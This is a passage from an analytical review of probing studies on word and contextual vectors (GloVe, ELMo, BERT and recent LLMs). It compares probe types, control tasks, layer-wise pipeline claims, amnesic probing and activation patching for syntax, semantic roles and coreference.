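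The layer 0 scores of the Penn Treebank model look too high for static vectors, however. Having only one vector per word limits any probe for the functions of prepositions. On that task, GloVe and the lexical layers of three ELMo versions trained on the larger text score between 51.5 and 55.3 per cent, while the Penn Treebank model's layer 0 scores 67.3. It also scores at least 6 points higher than they do on arc prediction. The vectors behind the published figures for this layer may contain some context, perhaps because of an error in extracting them. The layer's lead over GloVe is therefore weak evidence about word forms, and the inference that word-level knowledge comes first is also less secure.

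### A comparison that could settle the question

Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they ran GloVe, a random ELMo and a trained ELMo through the same probe. But their random encoder had no trained word vectors, their probe was linear, and they didn't remove repeated items.

A cleaner test would put a random LSTM on top of GloVe's vectors. CoVe, a translation encoder built on GloVe, already provides the trained version. GloVe alone, GloVe with random layers and CoVe would then differ in one respect at a time, except for the length of GloVe's vectors, which could be matched by padding. If the random layers scored close to CoVe, access to the sentence would explain most of the advantage from context, whereas a score close to GloVe would mean that training explained most of it. The same comparison on ELMo's lexical layer would repeat Tenney and colleagues' experiment on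 filtered data.

The test items matter as much as the encoders. Items like *Washington*, which occur in the training data with several labels, would be more informative than items whose words never occur there. The word alone can't settle the label, so any lead over GloVe on these items has to come from the sentence. Testing only unseen words would show how well each encoder handles new words, but GloVe's trained vectors help with those even without context. Repeating the test with a hundredth of the labels would show whether the probe had to learn the grammar itself, since Zhang and Bowman's random encoders lost their advantage when labels were that scarce.

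## Does the choice of probe decide the result?

Tenney and colleagues and Liu and colleagues probed the same GloVe vectors and the same ELMo, but on two tasks they measured very different gaps. On coreference, ELMo leads GloVe by 11 points in the first study and by almost nothing in the second. On named entities, it leads by 7 points in the first and by 30 in the second. Since the vectors are the same, the cause must lie in the tests or the probes, which differ in nearly every respect:

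| | Tenney and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | MLP | linear |
| Input for a pair | two vectors | two vectors and their entry-by-entry product |
| Words behind each vector | all words of the span, pooled | one word |
| Names | already marked, 18 types | to be found, 4 types |
| False coreference pairs | all pairs of mentions that don't corefer | one for each true pair, chosen at random |
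| True coreference pairs | 22% | 50% |
| Coreference score | F1 for true pairs | accuracy |

### Names: the same share of errors in both studies

The two studies' results for names nearly match when ELMo's gain over GloVe is expressed as a share of the distance between GloVe's score and 100. That share is 62 per cent in Tenney and colleagues' test and 63 per cent in Liu and colleagues'. For arc labels on web text, where the two studies agree anyway, the shares are 76 and 74 per cent. The gap for names is 30 points in Liu and colleagues' test mainly because GloVe falls 47 points short of a perfect score there, compared with 12 in Tenney and colleagues'.

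Most of the extra difficulty probably comes from having to find the names. In "Bank of America", the correct label for *America* is "continues the name of an organization", while in "She flew to America" the same word is a complete name and a location. Tenney and colleagues' probe receives all three words of the bank's name as one span, whereas Liu and colleagues' probe receives *America* alone. The usual scoring method for this dataset also counts a name as correct only if every word in it is labelled correctly. A probe that labels 85 per cent of the words in names correctly would get only 72 per cent of two-word names right if its errors were independent.

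Three other results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues also tested chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases. Chunking requires no knowledge of names, but the probe again has to find boundaries from one word's vector at a time. GloVe scored 62.3 and ELMo 90.0, a gap almost as wide as the one on names.

The second result is that GPT trails ELMo by 25 points on Liu and colleagues' name task, where the probe has to find the names, but by only 3 on Tenney and colleagues', where the names are already marked. GPT learned from text without capital letters, which help more with finding a name than with labelling one whose position is known. GPT's vectors also can't use later words, which may account for part of the difference. Tenney and colleagues found that BERT labelled marked names equally well with and without capitals, although BERT's makers recommend the version with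 capitals for finding names.

The depth of the probe can't explain much of the disagreement. When Liu and colleagues replaced their linear probe with an MLP, ELMo's score on names rose from 82.9 to 87.2. They didn't try this with GloVe, but an MLP would have to raise GloVe's score from 53 to 80 to narrow the gap with ELMo to 7 points. That is very unlikely, because any probe on GloVe must give *America* the same label in every sentence.

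### Coreference: a disagreement that remains

On coreference, ELMo closes 41 per cent of GloVe's distance from 100 in one study and 1 per cent in the other, so harder test items can't be the whole explanation. The scores also have different meanings, as a probe that always gives the same answer shows:

| Constant answer | Accuracy, balanced pairs | F1, balanced pairs | Accuracy, Tenney's pairs | F1, Tenney's pairs |
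|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | 50 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| "True" | 50 | 67 | 22 | 36 |

By Ray Choudhury and Kalra's count, the majority guess on Tenney and colleagues' pairs is "false". Liu and colleagues' pairs have no majority.

A rough conversion puts both studies on one scale. Suppose a probe's precision and recall are equal, so that both equal its F1 score F, and let π be the share of true pairs. The probe then misses a share π(1 − F) of all pairs and wrongly accepts an equal number of false ones. Its average accuracy on true and false pairs, counted equally, is

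½ [ F + 1 − π(1 − F)/(1 − π) ]

With π = 0.217, GloVe's F1 of 72.9 becomes 82.7 per cent and ELMo's 84.0 becomes 89.8. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 7, so the choice of score explains about a third of the disagreement and leaves 7 points unexplained.

The other encoders show whether the problem is peculiar to ELMo. Both studies rank the vectors in the same order on coreference: GloVe, ELMo, GPT, the 12-layer BERT and the 24-layer BERT. But Liu and colleagues' test shows a smaller gain from context for every encoder. The gains of each encoder's blended layers over its own lexical layer, in points, are:

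| Encoder | Tenney's F1 | Tenney's F1, converted | Liu's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 8.7 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT | 14.5 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 15.3 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 15.7 | 10.0 | 7.4 |

Something in Liu and colleagues' set-up seems to reduce the measured benefit of context by 3 to 7 points, and ELMo's benefit was the smallest to begin with. The linear probe can still detect a benefit, however, since the larger BERT shows a clear gain with it.

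Pooling whole spans should narrow the gap between GloVe and ELMo in Tenney and colleagues' test. With GloVe, pooling gives the probe all of "the former president" instead of a single word. ELMo's vector for *president* may already contain information about the other two words, so pooling should help ELMo less.

The false pairs are a more plausible cause. Liu and colleagues made each one by keeping the later mention of a true pair and replacing the earlier one with a mention of something else. The later mention therefore occurs equally often in true and false pairs, so the probe can't predict the answer from its vector alone. Tenney and colleagues' pairs aren't balanced this way, so their probe could learn that some mentions rarely corefer with anything else in the sentence. ELMo's vectors probably contain more clues to this than GloVe's do.

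The linear probe may also have trouble comparing the two mentions. Apart from a separate contribution from each word, its score for a pair of vectors a and b is

Σₖ wₖ aₖ bₖ

so it can compare an entry of one vector only with the same entry of the other. This works well for repeated words in GloVe. Two occurrences of *Obama* have identical vectors, and if all the weights are equal, the sum is just their dot product, which tends to be large for identical vectors. ELMo gives the two occurrences different vectors. Its vector for *it* might also store clues to what *it* refers to in different entries from those that describe *Disney* in the other vector. An MLP could learn to relate such entries, but this probe can't. That would fit the fall in its accuracy from ELMo's lexical layer to layer 2, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation.

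### Control tasks

A more powerful probe can find more in the vectors, but it can also learn more of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using random labels to measure how much a probe learns by itself. In their control task for parts of speech, every word type gets a tag drawn at random, with common tags drawn more often. If *dog* is tagged as a preposition, it keeps that tag in every sentence, in both training and testing. Grammatical information in the vectors doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag.

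Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, where the labels are random. A selective probe predicts the real labels well but can't memorise the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang's second task was to choose a word's head from all the words in the sentence. Its control task assigns each word type one of three rules at random: the head is the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. Here the simplest probe was bilinear. It scores a pair of vectors with Σⱼₖ Aⱼₖ aⱼ bₖ, which relates every entry of one vector to every entry of the other. On ELMo's layer 1, the results were:

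| Task and probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

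On parts of speech, the large MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real labels and by more than 20 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on real labels may come from the probe rather than from ELMo. The large MLP has 1,000 hidden units, but an MLP with 10 does almost as well on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make the MLPs more selective.

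The MLPs are, however, 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe at choosing heads. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the syntax in ELMo's vectors, and they accept that researchers may sometimes prefer an MLP for this reason.

The choice of probe can also reverse a comparison between vectors. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's lexical layer. For parts of speech, they found:

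| Vectors | Linear, accuracy (%) | Linear, selectivity | MLP, accuracy (%) | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |

Layer 2 is slightly more accurate than the untrained LSTM with the linear probe and slightly less accurate with the MLP. The random labels are much harder to learn from layer 2 than from the untrained LSTM, so layer 2's probe presumably relies less on recognising words. Its lower accuracy with the MLP therefore may not mean that training taught layer 2 nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang use the same argument to question whether layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2. Layer 1's probe may score higher only because the word itself is easier to recognise.

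For heads, even which layer is more selective depends on the probe. Layer 1 is slightly more selective than layer 2 with the bilinear probe (6.7 against 6.2), but less selective with the MLP (−1.0 against 1.4). Replacing the bilinear probe with the MLP also cuts layer 1's lead in accuracy over the untrained LSTM from 9.8 points to 6.0.

Hewitt and Liang didn't test GloVe, but their worry that probes memorise labels applies more to ELMo's high scores than to its lead over GloVe. A static vector identifies its word, so a large enough probe can memorise labels word by word from GloVe too, which shouldn't inflate ELMo's lead. But only ELMo would let a probe memorise which labels go with which combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected of their random encoders. A control task with one label per word type doesn't measure this second kind of memorisation.

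### The case for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines but reject selectivity as a way of choosing probes. Their first objection is that control tasks don't resemble language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has a single label everywhere. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most frequent label for new words. If u is the share of test words that are new, and m is the share of those with the most frequent label, the table's accuracy is

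1 − u(1 − m)

For example, if 3 per cent of the words are new and a fifth of those have the most frequent label, it is right 97.6 per cent of the time.

Choosing probes for selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question why memorising should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves memorising much of it, including its words. They would rather use the most accurate probe available, whatever its selectivity.

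The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often labelled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the MLP detected the plural ending and the proper noun as separate features and combined them in a way that ELMo doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe will mislead researchers more often. They also think researchers need an even better probe, because layer 2 failed to beat the untrained LSTM. In their view, the linear probe's result shows only that the information may be easier to access in the trained layer.

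GloVe and ELMo differ in practice largely in how easily a probe can extract information from them, and using only the best probe for each would hide some of that difference. But using the best probe is a useful check on the gap for syntax. Even with the best MLP that Pimentel and colleagues found for each kind of vector, static vectors left more than twice as much uncertainty about English arc labels as BERT did. A weak probe is therefore not the main reason static vectors do badly on that task.

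### Larger probes on ELMo

When a linear probe fails, either the vector lacks the information or the probe is too weak to extract it. Liu and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with two larger probes of nearly equal size. One was an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, which received one word's vector at a time. The other put a left-to-right LSTM with 200 units before the linear step, so it could also use the vectors of earlier words. If the linear probe was too weak, both larger probes should help about equally. If the word's vector lacked the information, the LSTM should help more, because it could find what was missing in the earlier vectors.

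They chose four tasks. Two were those on which the linear probe fell furthest behind complete systems: finding names and detecting words that need correcting. The other two require detailed syntax. One was to predict the phrase three levels above a word, its great-grandparent in the parse tree. The other was to identify conjuncts, the parts joined by a word such as *and*. In "old men and women", the first conjunct could be *men* or *old men*. They also trained a much larger network, with a two-layer LSTM running in both directions and an MLP on top, to estimate the highest score that ELMo's vectors allow:

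| Probe on ELMo | Names | Errors | Conjuncts | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 82.9 | 29.4 | 38.7 | 67.5 |
| MLP | 87.2 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 78.8 |
| Two-way LSTM and MLP | 90.1 | 48.3 | 87.1 | 90.4 |

The smaller LSTM probe did about as well as the MLP on names and errors, scoring 48.9 on errors. Liu and colleagues infer that the linear probe was simply too weak for these tasks. The LSTM beat the MLP by 6 points on great-grandparents and also by a large margin on conjuncts, so they conclude that ELMo's vectors lack information these two tasks require.

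That conclusion is a little too strong. By Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, a vector unique to its sentence contains all the information in that sentence, so the result shows only that an MLP of this size, trained on this much data, couldn't extract what it needed. Still, a low linear score is not a reliable sign of missing knowledge, since adding one hidden layer to the probe raised ELMo's score on error detection by 18 points.

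Liu and colleagues didn't include coreference in this test, although their linear probe had found almost no benefit from ELMo's context there.

### An experiment on coreference

Ray Choudhury and Kalra came closest to filling this gap, because they ran a linear probe and an MLP on the same balanced pairs from OntoNotes. Accuracy was as follows:

| Encoder | Linear (%) | MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.5 | 85.9 |
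| Random BERT | 60.4 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa | 72.9 | 87.4 |
| Random RoBERTa | 58.4 | 73.1 |

The MLP raises every score by 13 to 15 points, but the trained encoders' leads over the random encoder hardly change. BERT's grows from 10 points to 13, and RoBERTa's stays at 14. If GloVe and ELMo behaved the same way, a deeper probe would raise both scores without opening a gap between them, and the false pairs would become the most likely explanation for GloVe's lower score. But the result may not carry over to GloVe and ELMo, because a random encoder lacks GloVe's knowledge of words. The study's linear probe also averaged the two mentions' vectors, so it couldn't compare the mentions.

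A direct test would compare GloVe, ELMo's lexical layer and full ELMo on the same set of pairs, scored only by accuracy. Dropping surplus false pairs to balance the 27,800 test pairs in OntoNotes would leave about 12,000, enough to measure accuracy to within a point. Each kind of vector would go through Liu and colleagues' linear probe with the product, a bilinear probe and an MLP. Every probe would receive the same single word from each mention.

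If ELMo's lead over GloVe stayed near zero with the linear probe and grew to about 7 points with the MLP, the choice of probe would explain the disagreement. If the lead already appeared with the bilinear probe, the linear probe would be missing it because it compares only matching entries. If all three probes gave the same lead, the cause would have to be the pairs or the pooling of spans. Running the same probes on Liu and colleagues' pairs would then show whether their false pairs hide ELMo's advantage.

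## Where in the network the structure sits, and whether the model uses it

When a probe correctly labels *Mary* as ARG0 in "Mary pushed John", the information it uses may come from the word table, the encoder's weights, the contextual vectors or the probe itself.

The word table contains one static vector per word, and GloVe is only such a table. It can record that *Mary* is a person's name and *pushed* a past-tense verb, but nothing about this sentence. The encoder's weights are also fixed after training, but they determine how the encoder combines words, so they can capture general regularities, such as that the noun before an active verb usually names the one who acts. Only the contextual vectors can record that Mary does the pushing here, because the encoder computes them anew for each sentence. The probe adds what it learned from labelled examples, which includes at least which pattern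 of numbers goes with ARG0 and may include much of the grammar.

Probing the lexical layer alone tests how much of the probe's score comes from the word table, replacing the encoder with a random one tests how much comes from the trained weights, and control tasks test how much the probe can learn on its own. Finding where the structure sits in the contextual vectors requires comparing layers. None of these tests shows whether the encoder uses the structure to predict words.

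### The best layers for a probe

Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored 96.1 per cent on arc classification in the Penn Treebank with ELMo's first LSTM layer and 94.7 per cent with its second. The first layer also gave the best results overall in their other LSTM encoders, whereas in Transformers the middle layers did.

An LSTM encoder's top layer feeds the word-prediction step directly. Predicting the next word doesn't require an easily readable description of the current one, so the top layer can drop features that were useful in lower layers. Liu and colleagues describe higher LSTM layers as more specialised for the training task, but report no such steady trend in Transformers.

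The best layer also depends on the task. On coreference, the 24-layer BERT peaked near layer 21, far above the middle, whereas ELMo did best at its lexical layer.

The choice of ELMo layer hardly affects the comparison with GloVe on syntactic arcs. GloVe scored 77.5 on the same test, so even ELMo's second layer is 17 points ahead.

### How much a word's vectors vary

Ethayarajh compared a word's vectors across sentences without using a probe. One measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for all pairs of a word's occurrences. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. ELMo's lexical layer has a self-similarity of exactly 1, and the value falls with each layer above it.

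Raw cosine similarities can be misleading because contextual vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, even two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average similarity between random words.

The other measure is the largest share of a word's variation that lies along a single direction:

σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

Here the σ's are the singular values of the matrix of the word's vectors, one per occurrence, and σ₁ is the largest. The earlier figure of less than 5 per cent for BERT is the average of this share after a similar correction. The average is also below 5 per cent in every contextual layer of ELMo and GPT-2. Ethayarajh concludes that a static vector would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case. The low share also suggests that encoders don't just choose among a few fixed senses of a word, since a few senses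 would produce variation along only a few directions. Words such as *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the most variable vectors, although they have few senses.

The 5 per cent figure seems to describe variation around a word's average vector rather than the whole vector. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. If the vectors are about equally long, a single direction must account for at least 60 per cent of their total squared length. Yet Ethayarajh's uncorrected figure for the vectors of one word is only about 30 per cent. A word's average vector may therefore still describe much of each occurrence, and the 5 per cent figure means only that the variation around that average runs in many directions.

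Lower layers also seem to preserve more of what a word means on its own. Ethayarajh reduced each word's contextual vectors to a single static one and compared the results with GloVe on nine tests of word meaning. The vectors from BERT's layer 1 beat GloVe on seven tests, while those from layer 12 beat it on three.

### The pipeline claim

Older language-processing systems often labelled parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, then identified names, semantic roles and coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tests whether BERT's layers follow the same order. It applies eight edge-probing tasks to the frozen 24-layer BERT and uses two measures to locate each task among the layers.

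One measure uses the weights with which a probe blends the layers, as in ELMo. If s_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ, the centre of gravity is

Σ_ℓ ℓ s_ℓ

A probe that puts half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 12 has a centre of gravity of 8, even though it gives layer 8 no weight.

The other measure asks how many layers a probe needs. Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on up to all the layers. The gain from layer ℓ is

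Δ_ℓ = score(layers 0 to ℓ) − score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

Σ_ℓ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

Both sums start at layer 1, so they leave out what the probe already gets right from the lexical layer alone. Suppose F1 rises by 10 points at layer 1, 6 at layer 2 and 4 at layer 10. The expected layer is then (10 + 12 + 40)/20 = 3.1.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick report the traditional order, with parts of speech first, followed by constituents, syntactic arcs, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT gave the same general order. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about proto-roles and relations between nouns was spread over nearly all of them. Layer 1 was enough for many named-entity examples, and higher layers gradually resolved the rest.

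The two measures differ, however: for many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since simple statistics are enough to guess many labels. For example, the lexical layer alone gave the correct part of speech for 89 per cent of words.

Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. Higher up, the probe for semantic roles identified it as the thing that got smoked, and the entity label then changed to organization, which is correct for a sports team. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled *today* as a date, and only at higher layers labelled *china today* as the name of a broadcaster. These examples show the layers at which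 each label becomes readable, but they don't show that BERT used the role to correct the entity type.

### Depth or spread

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claim statistically and judged it inconclusive at best. Across the eight tasks, the traditional order correlated strongly with the expected layer (r = 0.93) but only weakly with the centre of gravity (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). The traditional order also correlated strongly with how unevenly the gains are spread across the layers (r = −0.87). Tasks considered more semantic have more evenly spread gains, which alone could produce the apparent order.

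A late expected layer can mean that BERT resolves a task throughout the network rather than in its later layers. If all 24 layers contribute equally, the expected layer is (1 + 2 + … + 24)/24 = 12.5, although no layer matters more than any other. The gains peak within the first four layers on all eight tasks, and at layer 1 on six of them, so spreading the gains more evenly raises the average even if the peak stays where it is.

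Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers. The numbers give an order, but the step from layer 1 to layer 2 may not do as much as the step from layer 11 to layer 12. They prefer Kendall's τ, which uses only ranks. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When they used τ to measure how late each task's gains come, the correlation with the traditional order was still strong (r = −0.79), but weaker than the correlation with spread.

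They then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for words and layers and can change both from sentence to sentence. They ran it on the 12-layer BERT with ten tasks, 20 random starting points and 30 passes through the training data. The tasks tested surface properties such as sentence length, syntax, and meaning. The layer with the highest weight correlated moderately with the order from surface to syntax to meaning (τ = 0.50), but the correlation almost disappeared without the surface tasks (τ = 0.13).

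This result is weaker evidence against a division between syntax and meaning than it looks. Niu and colleagues agree that two of the tasks classed as semantic, identifying a verb's tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, are arguably grammatical. If they are, they should be hard to separate by layer from the syntactic tasks.

GridLoc's results on individual sentences are stronger evidence against fixed stages. The layer that the probe weighted most heavily changed with the sentence and with the random starting point. On the tense task, that layer's position had a standard deviation of 2.4 layers across sentences in a 12-layer network. The most heavily weighted word was much more stable. In almost every layer, probes for tense put their weight on the verb, and probes for the subject's number put it on the subject.

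### Syntax and meaning in larger models

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model, mostly without training probes. To study syntax, they collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To study meaning, they paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

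Their measure checks whether sentences that are close together in one set have partners that are close together in the other. For each sentence in set A, they find its nearest neighbour, then look up how near the corresponding two sentences are in set B, where rank 1 means nearest. They do the same from B to A. With N sentences in each set, the similarity is

1 − (sum of all these ranks) / N²

If the sets are unrelated, the ranks average about N/2, so the 2N ranks add up to about N² and the similarity is about 0. If nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is close to 1.

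When Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by concatenating its last few token vectors, similarity between sentences with the same grammatical pattern stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again in the last. This partly agrees with the pipeline claim, because meaning becomes prominent only after several layers, but syntax stays prominent throughout.

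Much of the high syntactic similarity in the earliest layers may come from the word embedding table. A sequence of parts of speech is a crude description of syntax, and guessing a word's usual part of speech is right about nine times in ten, so static vectors in the right order would reveal most of the sequence. The test also can't show whether the model distinguishes "Mary pushed John" from "John pushed Mary", since both have the same sequence of parts of speech.

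To separate syntax from meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same pattern, so that their meanings roughly cancelled out. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the part of a sentence's vector x that lies along such an average v:

x′ = x − (x · v / v · v) v

The result is perpendicular to v. They tested the altered vectors on two tasks: identifying the sentence's part-of-speech pattern with a linear probe, and finding its paraphrase among the three most similar candidates. The best results from any layer were:

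| Removed from the vector | Pattern identified (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| The sentence's average for meaning | 85 | 66 |
| The sentence's average for syntax | 10 | 90 |
| A random sentence's average for meaning | 85 | 83 |
| A random pattern's average for syntax | 81 | 85 |

Removing syntax made the pattern almost impossible to identify and paraphrases slightly easier to find. Removing meaning did more harm to paraphrase finding than to pattern identification. The separation was less clean on the neighbour measure, where removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar. Together, the two averages account for at most about 40 per cent of a vector's squared length in the central layers. Two much smaller models, Qwen2 and Gemma 3, gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma 3 semantic similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

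Other work suggests that the best layer for semantic roles varies greatly between models. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, probed frozen models for the words that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" The best layer was 92 per cent of the way up the smaller GPT-2 and 71 per cent of the way up the larger one. In three sizes of the Pythia family, it was 17, 33 and 42 per cent of the way up. A rule that puts syntax in lower layers and semantic roles in higher ones can't account for such differences.

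### Information that a model need not use

A probe can find a property that the model never needed, so a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a property such as tense was the same throughout and therefore couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' sentence vectors, partly because the pretrained word vectors already contained it.

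The same caution applies to ELMo. A noun's role may be easy to read from its vector because the role affects which words come next, or because the vector comes from other calculations that happen to reflect the role. The probe scores would be the same in both cases.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes used the vector at the end of each sentence, and the middle layers generally worked best. On English sentences from standard tests of grammar, the probes separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than the models' own probabilities did.

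Probes trained only on English also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), the probe scored an acceptable Swedish sentence higher than an unacceptable one 83 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the model's probabilities. But on pairs of nearly identical Dutch sentences, the probabilities were more accurate than the probes in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested.

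The models may still use grammar when they predict words, despite the probe's advantage. A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning and on how common its words are, while a probe trained only to detect damage can disregard both. The probabilities do better than the probes on tests of whether a grammatical sentence describes something plausible.

### Amnesic probing

A more direct way to test whether the model uses a property is to remove it from the vectors and see how the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They train a linear probe for the property. The probe's weights give the directions it relies on, and a projection removes those directions from the vectors, just as Acevedo and colleagues' formula removes v. They then train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear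 probe does better than always guessing the most frequent label. Finally, the model predicts words from the altered vectors.

In the sentence "The lawyers were late" with *were* hidden, removing the subject's number from BERT's vectors should weaken the model's preference for *were* over *was* if BERT uses number to fill the gap, and should hardly change its predictions if BERT only stores it. Any removal does some damage, so the control is to remove equally many random directions.

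Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property from BERT was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on that property. This undermines the usual inference that a property matters to the model if a probe can decode it well.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model might still use a version of the property that the probe misses. It can also remove too much. Singular and plural nouns tend to refer to different things, for example, so deleting the directions for number may also delete some meaning.

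### An experiment on who leaves

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John does. Linguists call the first pattern object control and the second subject control. A rule that always picks the nearest noun as the one who leaves gets only the first sentence right.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used such sentences to compare what a probe can recover with what a model answers. They wrote 48 items, divided equally between English, Chinese and German and between the two patterns. The choice was always between the same two people, but Lu and colleagues measured it in three ways. For behaviour, they asked the model who leaves, or which of two paraphrases fits, and compared the probabilities of the answers. For the readout, they applied the model's own final step, which turns vectors into scores for possible next words, to the vectors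 at every layer. For the probe, they trained linear classifiers on the vectors of the two names and the verb. The readout and probe figures are for the best layer:

| Model | Behaviour (%) | Readout (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
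| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

The base models were trained only to predict text, while the instruct versions had further training to follow instructions. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own answers was widest in the small instruct version of Qwen3, which answered only 25 per cent of direct questions about subject control correctly, while a probe reached 90 per cent. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode the correct answer but tend to use a surface shortcut when they respond.

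Their own checks weaken this conclusion. Part of the ranking in the table comes from picking the best of many layers. With 48 items, random guessing would get at least 60 per cent right about one time in ten, so the best of many layers could easily reach that score by luck.

The probes may also have learned to recognise particular verbs rather than the relation. All eight German subject-control items use the same verb, *versprach* ("promised"), so a probe only needs to recognise that verb. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs missing from their training data, subject-control accuracy fell by 30 points or more in all six smaller models. Only the 14-billion-parameter model clearly passed, with a probe on one name and the verb scoring 95.8 per cent on familiar verbs and 94.4 per cent on new ones.

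But that model also answers well when the test is fairer. Its largest gap was on paraphrases of subject-control sentences, where it was right only 58 per cent of the time. When Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answer options, it was right on 94 to 96 per cent of subject-control items, though another scoring method, without this averaging, still gave 50 per cent. So the model with the strongest evidence of encoding the structure is also the one that least clearly fails to use it. In the models that clearly fail, the probe may be detecting little more than the verb.

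Two interventions in the same study are more informative. In the first, Lu and colleagues shifted the small instruct model's vectors along the direction its probe used, on 18 subject-control questions the model had got wrong and 14 object-control questions it had got right. No answer changed at any strength tested. The probe's direction evidently correlates with the answer but is not enough to control it.

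The second intervention, activation patching, replaces the vectors at one layer with those from another sentence. If the replacement comes from a sentence that the model handles correctly, it may rescue a wrong answer. To allow for the general disturbance, they subtracted the rescue rate for replacements from sentences that the model gets wrong. On direct questions about subject control, the largest effects were:

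| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for patching | Increase in rescue rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, base | 7 | 9 | 24 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, base | 18 | 18–20 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion, instruct | 16 | 26 | 37 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, instruct | 17 | 27 | 19 |

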